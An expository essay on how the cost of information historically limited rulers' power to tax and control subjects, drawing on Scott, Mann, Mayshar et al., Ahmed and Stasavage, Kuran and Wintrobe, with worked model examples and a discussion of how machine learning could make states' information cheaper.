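# How the cost of information limited rulers, and what machine learning changes

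## What states need to know, and how ignorance limits them

A government that wants to tax, conscript or police people has to know who they are, where they live, what they own, and which of them want it overthrown. For most of history rulers knew very little of this, and finding out was slow and expensive. Their ignorance affected how they raised money and whom they had to bargain with. It protected some of their subjects and left others at the mercy of a local lord. Machine learning, a family of computer methods that find patterns in data, now makes much of this information cheap, so it matters which limits on rulers depended on the expense and which had other causes.

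### Legibility

The subject's main concept, legibility, comes from *Seeing Like a State* by the political scientist James C. Scott (1998). Legibility is how far a state can identify, measure and compare the people, land and wealth it rules. Scott developed the idea through cases, starting with one about trees.

German princes in the late eighteenth century drew revenue from their forests and wanted to know how much timber they could sell each year without running out. The forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot to tag every tree with a nail, using five colours for five sizes of tree. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so the ones left over gave the count for each size. From these counts, foresters could work out the wood and revenue in the whole forest. Later foresters cleared the underbrush and planted single species of the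 same age in straight rows, and an official could run the resulting forest from tables in an office.

People were harder to count than trees, partly because most Europeans had no permanent surname until at least the fourteenth century. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott describes the Florentine *catasto* of 1427, an attempt to record the name, age, wealth, home and land of everyone in the city-state. Family names were rarer where there were fewer officials. About a third of households in Florence itself gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside.

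Measures varied as much as names. A *pinte* held 0.93 litres in eighteenth-century Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. A minister who wanted to compare harvests or grain prices between districts had to work out each local measure separately, and local lords did not want to help because they profited from adjusting the baskets used to measure grain.

States recorded land in a cadastre, an official register of land parcels with their boundaries, owners and often taxable value. A cadastral map numbers each parcel, and the register lists the taxpayer for each number. To gather information about people, states use a census, in which officials count the population and usually record ages, households and occupations. Social scientists call a state's ability to collect and process such information its information capacity, and they usually measure it by the state's censuses, registers and land surveys.

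In all these cases officials replaced a description that made sense to neighbours with a uniform one that a stranger could use. Alston and Carugati, in *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, define legibility more broadly, as what a state can reliably observe, measure and act upon. It helps to separate acting from observing and measuring, because a government can know exactly who owes it money and still fail to collect.

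### Two kinds of power

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished despotic power from infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with a queen who can shout "off with his head" and get her wish, provided the person is at hand. Reaching someone who is not at hand takes infrastructural power.

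Despotic power and control over daily life do not always go together. Roman emperors had enormous despotic power but little control over daily life in the provinces. Medieval European kings had little of either; Mann estimates that even the strongest states of the twelfth century absorbed less than 2 percent of national product. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to having both. Modern capitalist democracies are the reverse of Rome. They can tax income at source, which according to Mann no state could do before about 1850, and they can retrieve a great deal of information about every citizen. But if their leaders openly seized an opponent's property, everyone would recognise it as a coup.

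Western governments gained more information over the twentieth century than any emperor ever had, yet voting rights spread over the same period, which suggests that knowledge does not produce tyranny by itself. Mann adds, however, that a state's greater reach makes despotic treatment of individuals, and perhaps of marginal minorities, more likely, even where dominant groups remain as safe as before.

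He also found that techniques of control rarely stay with the state that invents them. Scribes in Mesopotamian temple-storehouses developed writing to keep accounts, and early empires relied on it. By about 1000 BC, with simpler alphabets, traders and village priests were using it too, and the small trading states of the Phoenicians and Greeks came to rival the empires. Techniques also spread from private firms to states. Soviet accounting and surveillance resembled methods that Western capitalist firms had pioneered.

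### One field, five steps

To tax a wheat field in early modern Europe, an official had to complete five steps: collect facts about the field, link them to a person, interpret them, verify them, and act on them.

To learn anything about a field, an official has to send someone there. The villagers may describe it by the days it takes to plough or the seed it needs, measures that are more useful to a farmer than acreage but almost useless to a stranger. So the official needs a surveyor, instruments and a fixed unit, and has to repeat the survey for every other field in the kingdom. Scott describes these surveys as long, costly campaigns that both ordinary people and local power-holders resisted. Usually the only collectors who regularly reached individual households and their fields were nobles and clergy, who took feudal dues and tithes for themselves.

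Even after measuring a field, a state had to identify its owner. A register entry for Luigi, son of Paolo, may fit several men. Some forms of tenure made the task harder. On a large Norwegian farm, each household held a share of the farm's value and no particular plot. In the Russian village of Novoselok, a household might work ten to fifteen scattered strips, which the village reshuffled as families grew and shrank. The villagers managed this easily with a few stakes, but an outsider could not record a single owner for each parcel. States mostly dealt with the problem by changing the tenure to suit the register, imposing individual ownership.

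To set a tax, an official who knows a plot's owner and area must also judge its soil, water, crop and likely harvest. Assessors graded land by soil class and assumed an average yield, but farmers rarely get an average year, so the same charge can be light one season and ruinous the next. Economists describe this difficulty in terms of the transparency of production, meaning how accurately an outsider can infer what a producer could have produced. Even a figure in bushels was ambiguous, because a lord who insisted on heaped bushels of wheat and rye could collect a quarter more rent than one who accepted level bushels.

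Rulers also had to judge whether the information they received was true. Since states often taxed whole communities, local officials had good reason to under-report people and acreage, hide trading profits and exaggerate storm damage. An official could order sample crop-cuttings, in which men cut and weigh the grain from a small patch, but he needed men whom the village could not bribe, and somebody to check on them. Under tax farming, the ruler sold the right to collect a tax to a private contractor, who paid an agreed sum and kept what he gathered. The ruler then needed to know much less, but gave up the contractor's profit. Modern states rely instead on third-party reporting, in which someone else, such as an employer or bank, gives the state information about a taxpayer. A peasant who ate his own wheat had no employer or bank to report on him.

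The last step is to act, and for this the official needs enforcement capacity, the ability to collect, punish or compel. Scott, citing the historian James Collins, reports that the *taille*, the main direct land tax in seventeenth-century France, often went entirely unpaid and that no community paid more than a third of its assessment. The crown filled the gap by forcing loans, selling offices and billeting soldiers on the towns. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from ignorance and how much from weakness, since the assessments may have been wrong, or right but uncollectable.

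Distance limited rulers no matter how good their records were. Mann estimates that a Near Eastern army before Alexander could march only 60 to 75 miles without outside supplies, and that about 100 miles remained the limit until the eighteenth century. Beyond that, even a ruler with good maps needed local allies to feed his troops.

### Which limits rest on ignorance

Any of these limits is information-dependent if it would vanish once the ruler could know everything relevant at no expense. Nobody will ever know everything, but the test separates limits caused by ignorance from limits with other causes, which the historical record tends to mix. The distinction also matters for judging how long a regime can last. If ignorance were the main thing holding rulers back, easily obtained information would bring them close to entrenched power, meaning rule that its subjects have no practical means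 of ending or replacing.

Six limits are candidates.

| Limit | What the ruler does not know | Would free knowledge remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden wealth | What people own and produce | Yes, though someone must still collect |
| Bargaining for consent | How much the owners of wealth could pay | Partly; they may also be able to fight, leave or stop producing |
| Dependence on intermediaries | What the local lord, tax farmer or official took and kept | Partly; the ruler could catch cheats but would still need hands |
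| Escape from registration | Who people are and where they have gone | Yes, where officers can reach them |
| Unseen opposition | Who wants the ruler gone | Mostly; a ruler whom nearly everyone opposes is still in trouble |
| Shortage of people to watch and read | What is in the letters, files and conversations that nobody has time for | Yes, by definition |

The most important cases are those in which ignorance was only part of what limited the ruler. An intermediary, such as a local lord or a tax farmer, knew things the ruler did not, but he also had men, horses and a claim on local loyalty, which he would keep even if the ruler learned everything he knew. Similarly, a king may have sought an assembly's consent because only its members knew what they could afford, or because they could raise troops against him. Better information would remove only the first reason. Opposition is often hard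 to judge because of preference falsification, in which people hide their real political views out of fear or prudence. This misleads dissenters about one another as well as misleading the ruler.

Other limits on rulers do not come from a lack of information. A ruler who had read every file in the country would still be mortal, and could still be constrained by a court with the power to strike down decrees, a rival general with his own army, or a foreign enemy with a larger one. Rulers also need soldiers who will shoot and workers who will turn up, and knowing which regiment will refuse an order does not supply another regiment. Information helps a little, since a ruler who hears early about wavering officers can dismiss them, but only if there are reliable people to promote in their place.

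### What simplified records destroy, and what ignorance permits

Scott thought that legibility could harm states as well as the people in them. In his example of the German forests, the first planting of spruce grew very well, partly because it lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up, but the second did badly. A forestry study that Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters had cleared away the underbrush and dead wood, and with them the insects, birds and fungi that renewed the soil. Peasants had already lost their grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, none of which had appeared in the revenue tables.

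Land registers can do the same to a village. Scott describes a hypothetical village that combines real Southeast Asian practices. Fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up, and when a tree is felled, the trunk goes to the family that planted it, the branches to the neighbours and the leaves to the poor. The village also sets land aside for widows with children. A register with one owner per parcel cannot record these arrangements, and they lose their standing once courts enforce the register.

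In *Perhaps. And Sometimes*, a reply in the same 2010 Cato Unbound debate, the economist Brad DeLong argues that local arrangements protect people from the state only sometimes. His example is the Roman emperor Justinian, who complained in 542 that private individuals were drawing soldiers away from their duties and keeping them on their estates. Anoup, a tenant of the great landlord Flavius Apion, was legally a free man, but he wrote to Apion as a "wretched slave" begging for mercy over a debt. The emperor was far away and could not see into the countryside, and Anoup's letter does not suggest that this made him freer. DeLong argues that a state that cannot see its society cannot curb bandits or local magnates. He grants that being able to see it does not protect people from the state's own terror or clumsiness.

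This is a good reply, but the example proves slightly less than it seems to. Justinian must have known about the practice, since he banned it. He presumably lacked a list of which soldiers were on which estate, and free knowledge would have given him one. But as DeLong points out, Apion had himself headed the emperor's bureaucracy, and the list would have been of little use if the man it implicated ran the office that had to act on it. Anoup's trouble came at least as much from an elite rival of the emperor as from the emperor's ignorance.

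In his closing answer, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott concedes most of the argument. He says that he does not defend all local practice, that it often includes oppression, and that legibility is a capacity whose worth depends on how it is used. In his own imagined village, for example, people facing famine stop feeding wives who have not yet borne children and expect them to go back where they came from. When information is easier to get, power moves from the village and the magnate towards the centre, so whether Anoup gains depends on whether the centre treats him better than they do.

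### What machine learning can make cheaper

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples with known answers, and the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its own answers come close to them. A program trained on satellite photographs of many fields, along with the weights of their harvests, can estimate from a photograph the harvest of a field that nobody has visited.

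Long before computers, governments used easily observed signals to estimate things that were harder to measure. France's door-and-window tax, from the 1790s, was based on the idea that the number of openings in a house tracks its size, so an assessor only had to walk around the outside and count them. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer windows, and Scott reports that their health suffered for over a century. Machine learning can weigh hundreds of such signals together, which should make the estimate more accurate and ways to evade it harder to find, although people who learn which signals count will still try.

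Machine learning could also help with the shortage of people to watch and read. Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, can summarise letters, complaints and case files, and related systems recognise faces, handwriting and buildings in pictures. Programs can also do record linkage, which means matching entries in separate files that refer to the same person, firm or property. A clerk in 1427 needed a fixed surname to do this well, but a program can combine a misspelt name, an approximate age, an address and a relative's name to estimate how likely it is that two entries describe the same person.

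Of the five steps, machine learning helps most with linking and interpreting. It makes collecting easier where people already leave traces, in photographs, payments or messages, but hardly helps elsewhere. It helps somewhat with verifying, because a program can compare every return with every other source and flag the odd ones. But somebody has to produce honest figures to train it on, and *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay, points out that officials whose careers depend on a model's report can direct their subordinates to write the documents the model uses. Machine learning helps least with acting, because somebody still has to make the visit even if software drafts the demand and chooses whom to visit first.

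Scholars disagree about whether this answers Scott's warning. Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, argue that a state no longer has to simplify society to make it legible, because the categories can emerge from the data instead of from an official's form. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes using language models to make legible, at scale, the human meaning that standard metrics had left out. On this view, a state could record the village's rules about fallen fruit more or less as the villagers tell them.

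*AI as Social Technology* is more doubtful. A trained model is a compressed summary, and training for good results on average means accepting worse ones in rare cases and for small groups, possibly with no sign that anything is wrong. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew survey in which 27 percent of Facebook users said that the company's advertising categories misrepresented them, while another 11 percent had no category. The survey is weak evidence about current models, which can infer far more than an old advertising system could, but it does show that a company can hold a great deal of data about people and still describe them wrongly.

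Better models will reduce these errors but not eliminate them, so real rulers will still face a tradeoff that the all-knowing ruler in the thought experiment would not. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes this tradeoff for political threats. A predictive system gives a score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies an arrest. If the threshold is low, the police punish harmless people, who then have a grievance, but if it is high, they miss real conspirators.

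## Models of taxing people whose output the ruler cannot see

Rulers who learned more about their subjects often gained soldiers, roads or money at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the information mattered by itself. A formal model can hold everything else fixed and change only what the ruler knows. The most useful one for this purpose is in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (Mayshar, Moav and Neeman, 2017). It is a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) wants work from another (the agent) but cannot watch the work being done. Here the principal is a state that owns or taxes the land, and the agent is a farmer.

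### A farmer and an unreliable signal

Each plot yields a high harvest, H, or a low one, L. The harvest is high only if the farmer works hard and natural conditions are good, and conditions are good with probability p. The farmer chooses how hard to work before knowing the conditions. At the end of the year the state can count the harvest, but it sees neither the effort nor the conditions, so a low harvest could be due to a lazy farmer or a flood. In an appendix, Mayshar and colleagues analyze a version in which the farmer hides part of the harvest, and they get similar results.

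The state gets a signal about the conditions, such as the height of a river. The signal is right with probability q, which the model uses to measure how transparent production is. At q = 0.5 the signal is no better than a coin toss, and at q = 1 it is always right.

A farming family needs m in food to last the year, and another γ if the farmer works hard. Since the family has no savings, the state must leave it at least m + γ after every harvest, including bad ones. A farmer who shirks also gets this amount but needs only m. To make hard work worthwhile, the state can pay a bonus, a, after a high harvest, either alone or together with a threat to evict any farmer who has a low harvest when the signal indicates that conditions were good. An evicted farmer becomes a servant in town and lives at subsistence. The state also loses x in output from an eviction while it finds and trains a replacement.

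If the state uses bonuses alone, the average bonus has to cover the cost of effort:

pa = γ

If it also evicts, the farmer has a second reason to work. Shirking raises the chance of eviction by pq, the probability that conditions were good and that the signal shows it. Let V be the value to the farmer of keeping the plot, counting all future years, with each year worth δ times the one before. The condition becomes:

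pa + pqδV = γ

The threat of eviction now gives farmers some of their incentive to work, so the state can pay a smaller bonus. But even hard-working farmers will sometimes lose their plots, when conditions were bad and the signal wrongly indicates that they were good. This happens with probability μ = (1 − p)(1 − q) each year, and costs the state μx on average. The state therefore compares what it saves on bonuses with what it loses on mistaken evictions.

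### Working the numbers

Mayshar and colleagues choose values to suit the ancient Near East. They set H = 1.1, L = 0.6 and p = 0.8, so the average harvest of a hard-working farmer is 1 and about one year in five is bad. Food costs m = 0.5 and effort costs γ = 0.1. They set δ = 0.75, which matches the customary interest rate of one-third on grain loans, and x = 2, so replacing a farmer costs two average harvests.

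With bonuses alone, a = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The farmer gets 0.6 plus an average bonus of 0.1, which leaves 0.10 after covering food and effort. The state gets the remaining 0.30. None of this depends on q, because the state ignores the signal.

To see when eviction pays, we need V. A hard-working farmer expects pa this year and keeps the plot with probability 1 − μ, so V = pa/[1 − δ(1 − μ)]. Putting this into the condition for effort gives the state's saving on bonuses:

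pqδγ / [1 − δ(p + q − 2pq)] = 0.06q / (0.4 + 0.45q)

The cost of mistaken evictions is μx = 0.4(1 − q). When the signal is worthless (q = 0.5), evicting would save the state about 0.05 on bonuses but lose it 0.20 on mistaken evictions, so it does not evict. The saving equals the cost when 9q² + 2q − 8 = 0, which has the positive solution q ≈ 0.84, and the state evicts only when q is above this threshold.

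| Accuracy of the signal (q) | Farmer's surplus | Cost of mistaken evictions | State's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything below 0.84 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Just above 0.84 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.327 |
| 1.00 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.371 |

As the signal goes from opaque to perfect, the state's income rises by roughly a quarter, from 0.30 to about 0.37, and the farmer's surplus falls from 0.10 to about 0.03. The farmer loses about two-thirds of the surplus right at the threshold, but the state gains almost nothing there because the money is spent on evicting and replacing about 3 in every 100 hard-working farmers each year. As the signal improves further, the farmer loses very little more, and the state gains mainly because it makes fewer mistakes.

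This implies that near the threshold, secure tenure is very valuable to farmers and costs the ruler almost nothing, so even a weak custom against eviction might survive there. At q = 1, the same custom would cost the ruler 0.07 per plot every year.

The drop is this sudden only because the state must evict either all suspects or none. Mayshar and colleagues also consider a state that can evict suspects with any probability. With the same numbers, it would begin to evict a few suspects at q ≈ 0.63 and would evict all of them from about 0.95. The farmer's surplus would fall gradually between those points, by the same total amount.

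Even a perfectly accurate signal leaves the farmer 0.03, because the threat of eviction only works on someone with something to lose. This remainder approaches zero as farmers become very patient. The farmer is protected by the high cost of finding a replacement as well as by opacity. If x were 1 instead of 2, the threshold would fall from 0.84 to about 0.71, and if x were below 0.48, the state would gain by evicting even on a signal no better than a coin toss.

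When the state never evicts, the farmer in effect owns the land. Mayshar and colleagues contrast this with the economist Douglass North's account, in which rulers grant property rights to encourage investment. Their model has no investment, and the ruler leaves farmers on the land because evicting them on bad information costs more than it brings in.

### Kings and governors

Most rulers did not deal with farmers directly. In the extended version of the model, a governor collects taxes from a district's farmers and passes revenue to a king. The governor knows whether the year was good or bad, but the king has only a signal, with its own accuracy. After a good year, the governor can therefore report a bad one and keep the difference.

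If the king cannot see what the district produces, he does best to accept the low figure every year. The governor then keeps everything extra from the good years and never loses the post. Once the king's signal is accurate enough, he dismisses any governor who reports a bad year when the signal indicates a good one, and the governor keeps less. If good years are as common and governors as patient as in the farming example, a perfectly informed king can reduce the governor's share of the extra from 100 percent to about 29 percent.

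This king loses much more revenue through ignorance than the state did in the single-level example, where it collected 0.30 out of a possible 0.37 without using any signal. The harvests are the same as in that example, and a low one only just feeds the farmer, so a bad year yields no revenue and a king who always accepts the low figure collects nothing. The governor can hide the revenue itself, whereas the farmer could hide only his effort because the state counted the grain. This comparison suggests that dependence on intermediaries is a more serious information problem for rulers than peasants' hidden effort.

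The effect of better information also depends on who gets it. If governors learn more about their farmers while the king learns nothing new about the districts, the governors collect more and the king still gets the bad-year amount. His subordinates become richer and more dangerous to him. One remedy is to stop officials from building up local knowledge. Mayshar and colleagues cite the economic historian Debin Ma, who attributes imperial China's long survival partly to the rotation of provincial officials.

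### Egypt and Mesopotamia

Mayshar and colleagues use the model to explain why three ancient farming societies had such different institutions.

In Egypt the Nile flooded its valley every summer, and farmers held the water in basins behind dikes for about two months before sowing. The crop had no other source of moisture, so all the fields in a basin did about equally well in a given year. Harvests varied a lot from year to year, but anyone who knew the height of the flood could estimate what a field should yield. Officials recorded the flood's peak as early as the third millennium BCE. In the Middle Ages the government used the peak to calculate its revenue in advance, and Mayshar and colleagues conjecture that the pharaohs did the same.

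Farming in Egypt was therefore transparent to both local lords and the king, and the model implies that neither farmers nor governors should have had secure tenure. The few private leases that survive from antiquity ran for only one year. In the early Old Kingdom, the pharaoh could revoke governors' posts, and their sons did not inherit them. Egypt's cities remained administrative centres with little wealth of their own.

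In southern Mesopotamia, the Tigris and Euphrates ran low in autumn, when farmers needed water, and high in late spring, when a flood could ruin the ripe crop. Farmers relied on an elaborate system of canals, and the local elites who managed it knew how much water each field had received, but a distant king did not. As the model implies, tenants worked land that belonged to temples and urban families, and the local elites were very hard to remove. Sargon of Akkad united the city-states in about 2350 BCE, but he had to govern through royal officials working beside the old local rulers, and his state lasted less than two centuries. The next attempt, by the city of Ur, lasted about a century.

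In the north, farmers depended on rain, and both rainfall and terrain varied from place to place, so even a local lord could not easily tell whether a family that reported a bad year was lying. Documents from the town of Nuzi in the mid-second millennium BCE show that many families owned the land they worked, although they regularly lost it to richer neighbours through debt.

The theory also improves on the historian Karl Wittfogel's older argument that irrigation needed despots to build and run it. His critics pointed out that communities had built the canals and dikes before strong central states existed, and went on managing them locally afterwards. Mayshar and colleagues reverse the causation and argue that irrigation made farming easier to observe and therefore easier to tax.

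All this fits the model quite well, but three societies are too few to separate the effect of information from that of their other differences. Boats could carry grain down the Nile, while northern Mesopotamian rulers had to move it overland. Mayshar and colleagues accept that this was another major reason northern states stayed small. Deserts also kept Egyptian peasants from leaving and foreign armies from invading. Much of the evidence about Egyptian villages comes from the medieval period or later, and even in those periods the same families customarily kept the same fields.

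The southern Mesopotamian case has a more basic problem, which is that the elites who managed the canals could cut off a farmer's water as well as observe his crop. Mayshar and colleagues count this control as a form of transparency. That is reasonable for their purposes but unhelpful for identifying a limit that depended on information, because a king who knew everything the canal managers knew would still have had to take control of the canals from them.

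They also cite a modern comparison from the mining regions of eastern Congo, where Raul Sanchez de la Sierra found that when the price of coltan rose, rival armed groups stopped fighting and one of them established a monopoly of force. A rise in the price of gold had no such effect. Coltan ore is bulky and hard to hide, while a miner can conceal gold in a pocket. The two minerals surely differ in other ways, but this is closer to a test of transparency than a comparison of whole civilisations is.

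### Councils and tax officials

The farmers in this model can shirk, but they cannot rebel, leave or negotiate. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, assume a similar lack of information. They ask when a ruler would accept council governance, in which the executive must share decisions with a council it does not control.

As a simplified example, suppose a district can spare either 10 sacks of grain or 4, with equal odds, and its people will revolt or leave if the ruler demands more than they can spare. A ruler who does not know which amount they can spare can ask for 4 sacks and always get them. Asking for 10 brings in 5 on average, but half the time the people revolt or leave, so it is the worse choice if that loses the ruler more than 2 further sacks. A ruler who knew the amount would collect 7 on average, so the information is worth up to 3 sacks.

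The ruler can ask people who know what the district can spare, such as the heads of local families. But if they can only give advice, they will always plead poverty, because the ruler would take the extra sacks. To answer honestly, they need something in return, such as a say over the rate or how the ruler spends the money. Suppose they settle on 8 sacks when the district has 10 to spare and 4 when it has 4. The ruler now collects 6 sacks on average, and when the district has 10 to spare, the people keep 2 that a fully informed ruler would have taken.

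The ruler can instead employ officials to measure the harvest. The ruler can then collect 7 sacks without sharing power, but has to pay the officials. In the example, this is better for the ruler than the council if measurement costs less than 1 sack per district. The council keeps its position only while it is the cheaper source of information, so it would lose that position if surveying became cheap enough.

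If every district could spare exactly 7 sacks, the ruler would not need to ask anyone. Ahmed and Stasavage therefore expect councils to be more common where farmland quality varies over short distances, and they test this with data on early societies.

Ahmed and Stasavage argue in *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* that their mechanism implies no lock-in, so council governance should change when technology makes production easier to observe. They add that variation in farmland should matter only where the threat of revolt or departure is strong enough to constrain the ruler. Without that threat, a ruler could demand 10 sacks everywhere and seize whatever was there.

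Stasavage developed the argument in a 2020 book, *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*. A Cato Institute review describes two of its cases, in which conquerors with traditions of consultation took over a working bureaucracy. The Arab caliphs inherited the Sasanian Empire's administration when they conquered Iraq, and were soon able to rule without assemblies. The Mongols gave up similar traditions after they conquered China. Both cases fit the theory, but conquest itself could also explain them, since a conqueror has a victorious army and many new subjects who were never promised a say.

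Councils may also exist for reasons unrelated to grain. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) models a leader who promises supporters rewards for helping him win power. Once in power, he is tempted to break his promise. Supporters who foresee this will not fight very hard, so a leader does better by giving them a court or council where they can act together to bring him down if he cheats. Even a ruler with perfect information about every field would need such a council for his supporters to trust him.

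Easier measurement should therefore weaken a council that the ruler consults about the harvest, but not one made up of the people who put him on the throne. Myerson's council may offer taxpayers little protection, since it represents the ruler's supporters, who might be happy to see everyone else taxed more heavily. Taxpayers would need other leverage. According to a summary of Stasavage's book by PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, rulers also needed consent to conscript soldiers, and people in small states could leave.

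### Force, exit and promises

Each model's results depend on what it assumes people can do to one another. Mayshar and colleagues assume that the state already has a monopoly of force, faces no foreign rivals, and can punish only by eviction. They admit that they have not resolved why a ruler would not have farmers beaten instead, which hurts the victim and costs very little. If such punishments were available, farmers could lose even the last 0.03 of their surplus under a perfectly accurate signal.

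The option to leave has the opposite effect. In the model, an evicted farmer has nowhere good to go. If farmers could instead move to a neighbouring kingdom and enjoy a surplus of 0.05 a year, the state would have to leave them at least that much to keep them, however much it knew. Rulers who wanted to benefit fully from better information would have to close the border or make an agreement with their neighbours.

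The most doubtful assumption Mayshar and colleagues make is that the state pays the bonuses it has promised. Their reason is that if it cheated one farmer, the rest would stop believing it. Slantchev and Kravitz (2018), in *No Taxation Without Administration*, study early modern European kings who could not make binding promises. The king in their model cannot commit to spending taxes as his subjects would like, or to forgetting what he learns about their wealth.

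Someone who pays a heavy tax without protest reveals that he can afford it, and the king will ask for more next time. People therefore resist taxes they could pay. A king has no reason to believe complaints of poverty, but he may well believe a revolt, since few people would risk their lives against a royal army over a tax they could easily afford. Slantchev and Kravitz use this to explain why kings often granted tax relief after crushing a revolt. They cite a count of 35 tax revolts in France between 1514 and 1675, mostly by people with little chance of winning.

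When the king in this model knows exactly how much his subjects have, he sets very high taxes and nobody revolts. He leaves them only what they could expect to gain by fighting, so they pay. Slantchev and Kravitz argue that better assessment of wealth could by itself have produced the modern tax state, without larger armies, parliaments or more public services. This is a strong claim, because kings acquired most of those things over the same centuries.

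The model suggests caution about treating an absence of revolts as consent. Revolts may stop because taxes have become fairer, or because the government now knows precisely how much people will bear. Even a fully informed king has to leave his subjects whatever they could expect to gain by revolting. He knows exactly where that limit is, but he is still bound by it. If his army doubled, he could take more without learning anything new.

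### Machine learning as a rise in q

The simplest way to put machine learning into these models is to raise q. A program that estimates rainfall, soil moisture and likely yields from satellite images gives the ruler a better signal of natural conditions. It provides much the same information about a rain-fed hillside as the flood gauge did about the Nile valley. In the all-or-nothing version of the farming model, raising q from 0.6 to 0.8 would change nothing, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would take two-thirds of farmers' surplus. A few years without visible harm would therefore be weak evidence that the technology is harmless.

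In another variant, Mayshar and colleagues let the state decide whether to pay to monitor the farmer's effort. It does so only if monitoring is accurate and cheap enough, and machine learning can make it both more accurate and cheaper. In the council example, cheaper measurement alone made the ruler stop consulting.

But the model treats q as a fact of geography that nobody can alter, and Mayshar and colleagues deliberately set aside the possibility that farmers change their crops to make their output harder to judge. Real people would change their behavior, as French peasants did when they built houses with fewer windows. q also differs between levels of the state. A program that learns from district officials' reports may improve the governor's view of the farmers much more than the king's view of the governor, and the two-level model implies that this would strengthen the governor.

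Errors are a larger problem. The two-level model assumes that the signal's mistakes are independent from plot to plot, so every hard-working farmer faces the same chance of wrongful eviction, about 3 percent a year at the threshold. A trained program tends to do worse on rare cases, so it is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly on an unusual soil. If it never recognises bad conditions on such a plot, the farmer there will be evicted the first time the harvest fails, and the chance of that is 20 percent each year.

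The farmer in the model sees the same signal as the state. This makes the threat of eviction more effective, because everyone can tell that the ruler is applying a rule. If the state keeps its estimates secret, farmers cannot distinguish a justified eviction from a corrupt one, and have less reason to believe that hard work will protect them. Publishing the estimates would therefore help the ruler in some ways, although it would also give wrongly accused farmers evidence for an appeal.

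Modern tax offices already had a very good signal of many people's income before machine learning. Mayshar and colleagues link the growth of government over the past century to the move from self-employed farming to wage labour, which leaves a paper trail. When an employer reports a worker's salary, the tax office has little left to infer. The models apply most directly to people whose income nobody else reports, such as small farmers, street traders and other self-employed people, and to wealth that its owners have hidden.

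## Models of rulers who cannot see their opponents or trust their officials

A tax office can learn a worker's wages from the employer, but nobody can tell a ruler with much confidence whether that worker would join an uprising. Economists and political scientists have modeled rulers who face this problem, and they disagree about how much safer a ruler would be with better surveillance.

### Ten people and a protest

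In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argues that certain major revolutions took people by surprise because opponents of a government pretend to support it (preference falsification) for as long as the opposition looks weak. The government can therefore seem unshakeable until a minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger, and then lose its support very quickly.

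Suppose ten people all want the government gone but differ in how many others must be protesting before they will join. The first will protest alone, the second needs one other protester, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first goes out, the second follows, and soon all ten are protesting.

If the second person needs two companions instead of one, the first protests alone and the other nine stay at home. A poll that everyone answered honestly would give the same result for both groups, because all ten people in each want the government gone.

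A ruler who knew everyone's number could stop the original protest with one arrest. If the police arrest the first person, nobody starts. If they arrest the fourth, three people protest, and the fifth, who needs four companions, stays at home. Arresting the tenth achieves almost nothing, because the other nine protest anyway. But if everyone from the second person on needs one companion fewer, two people are willing to start alone, and no single arrest will keep the rest at home. The police would have to arrest both starters.

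Arrests can also backfire. Suppose that in the original group, arresting the fourth person angers the six people who would have joined later, so that each of them now needs one fewer companion to protest. All nine remaining people then protest.

So the ruler needs to know about particular people, and some of them may not know their own number until the day comes. Surveillance can find someone who complains loudly or organises others, but it will have more trouble finding the fifth person, who has never done anything.

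### Applause and fear

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, argued that a ruler cannot find out whether people love him or only obey him, because his power gives them a reason to pretend. One of Wintrobe's examples is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending him every prize, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The more a ruler threatens people, the less he learns about who is loyal, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

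Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues point out in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024) that the last step does not necessarily follow. A repressive state hides discontent, but it also has security forces ready, so it can head off a challenge more easily. In their model, a ruler may be popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. The public always cheers a popular ruler and sometimes cheers an unpopular one out of fear. The ruler then decides whether to call out the security forces, which he would rather avoid but which always keeps him in power. The opposition decides whether to challenge him, and wins only if he is unpopular and has not called out the security forces.

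As an illustration, suppose the ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and the opposition challenges only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of winning. In a moderately repressive regime, the public might cheer an unpopular ruler 60 percent of the time. The chance that a cheered ruler really is popular is then

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.53

Suppose also that a ruler who calls out the forces loses the equivalent of 60 percent of the value of holding power in the moderate regime, but only 20 percent in a severe one.

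| Regime | Chance that the public cheers an unpopular ruler | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | What happens after the cheers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 77% | Neither side acts, and the ruler survives |
| Moderate | 60% | 53% | The ruler gambles, the opposition challenges, and he falls 47% of the time |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | The ruler calls out the forces every time, often needlessly, and survives |

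The dictator's dilemma is therefore most dangerous in intermediate cases. Gehlbach and colleagues compare this gamble to the speech that Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, gave in late 1989 to a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He seems to have expected support, but the crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

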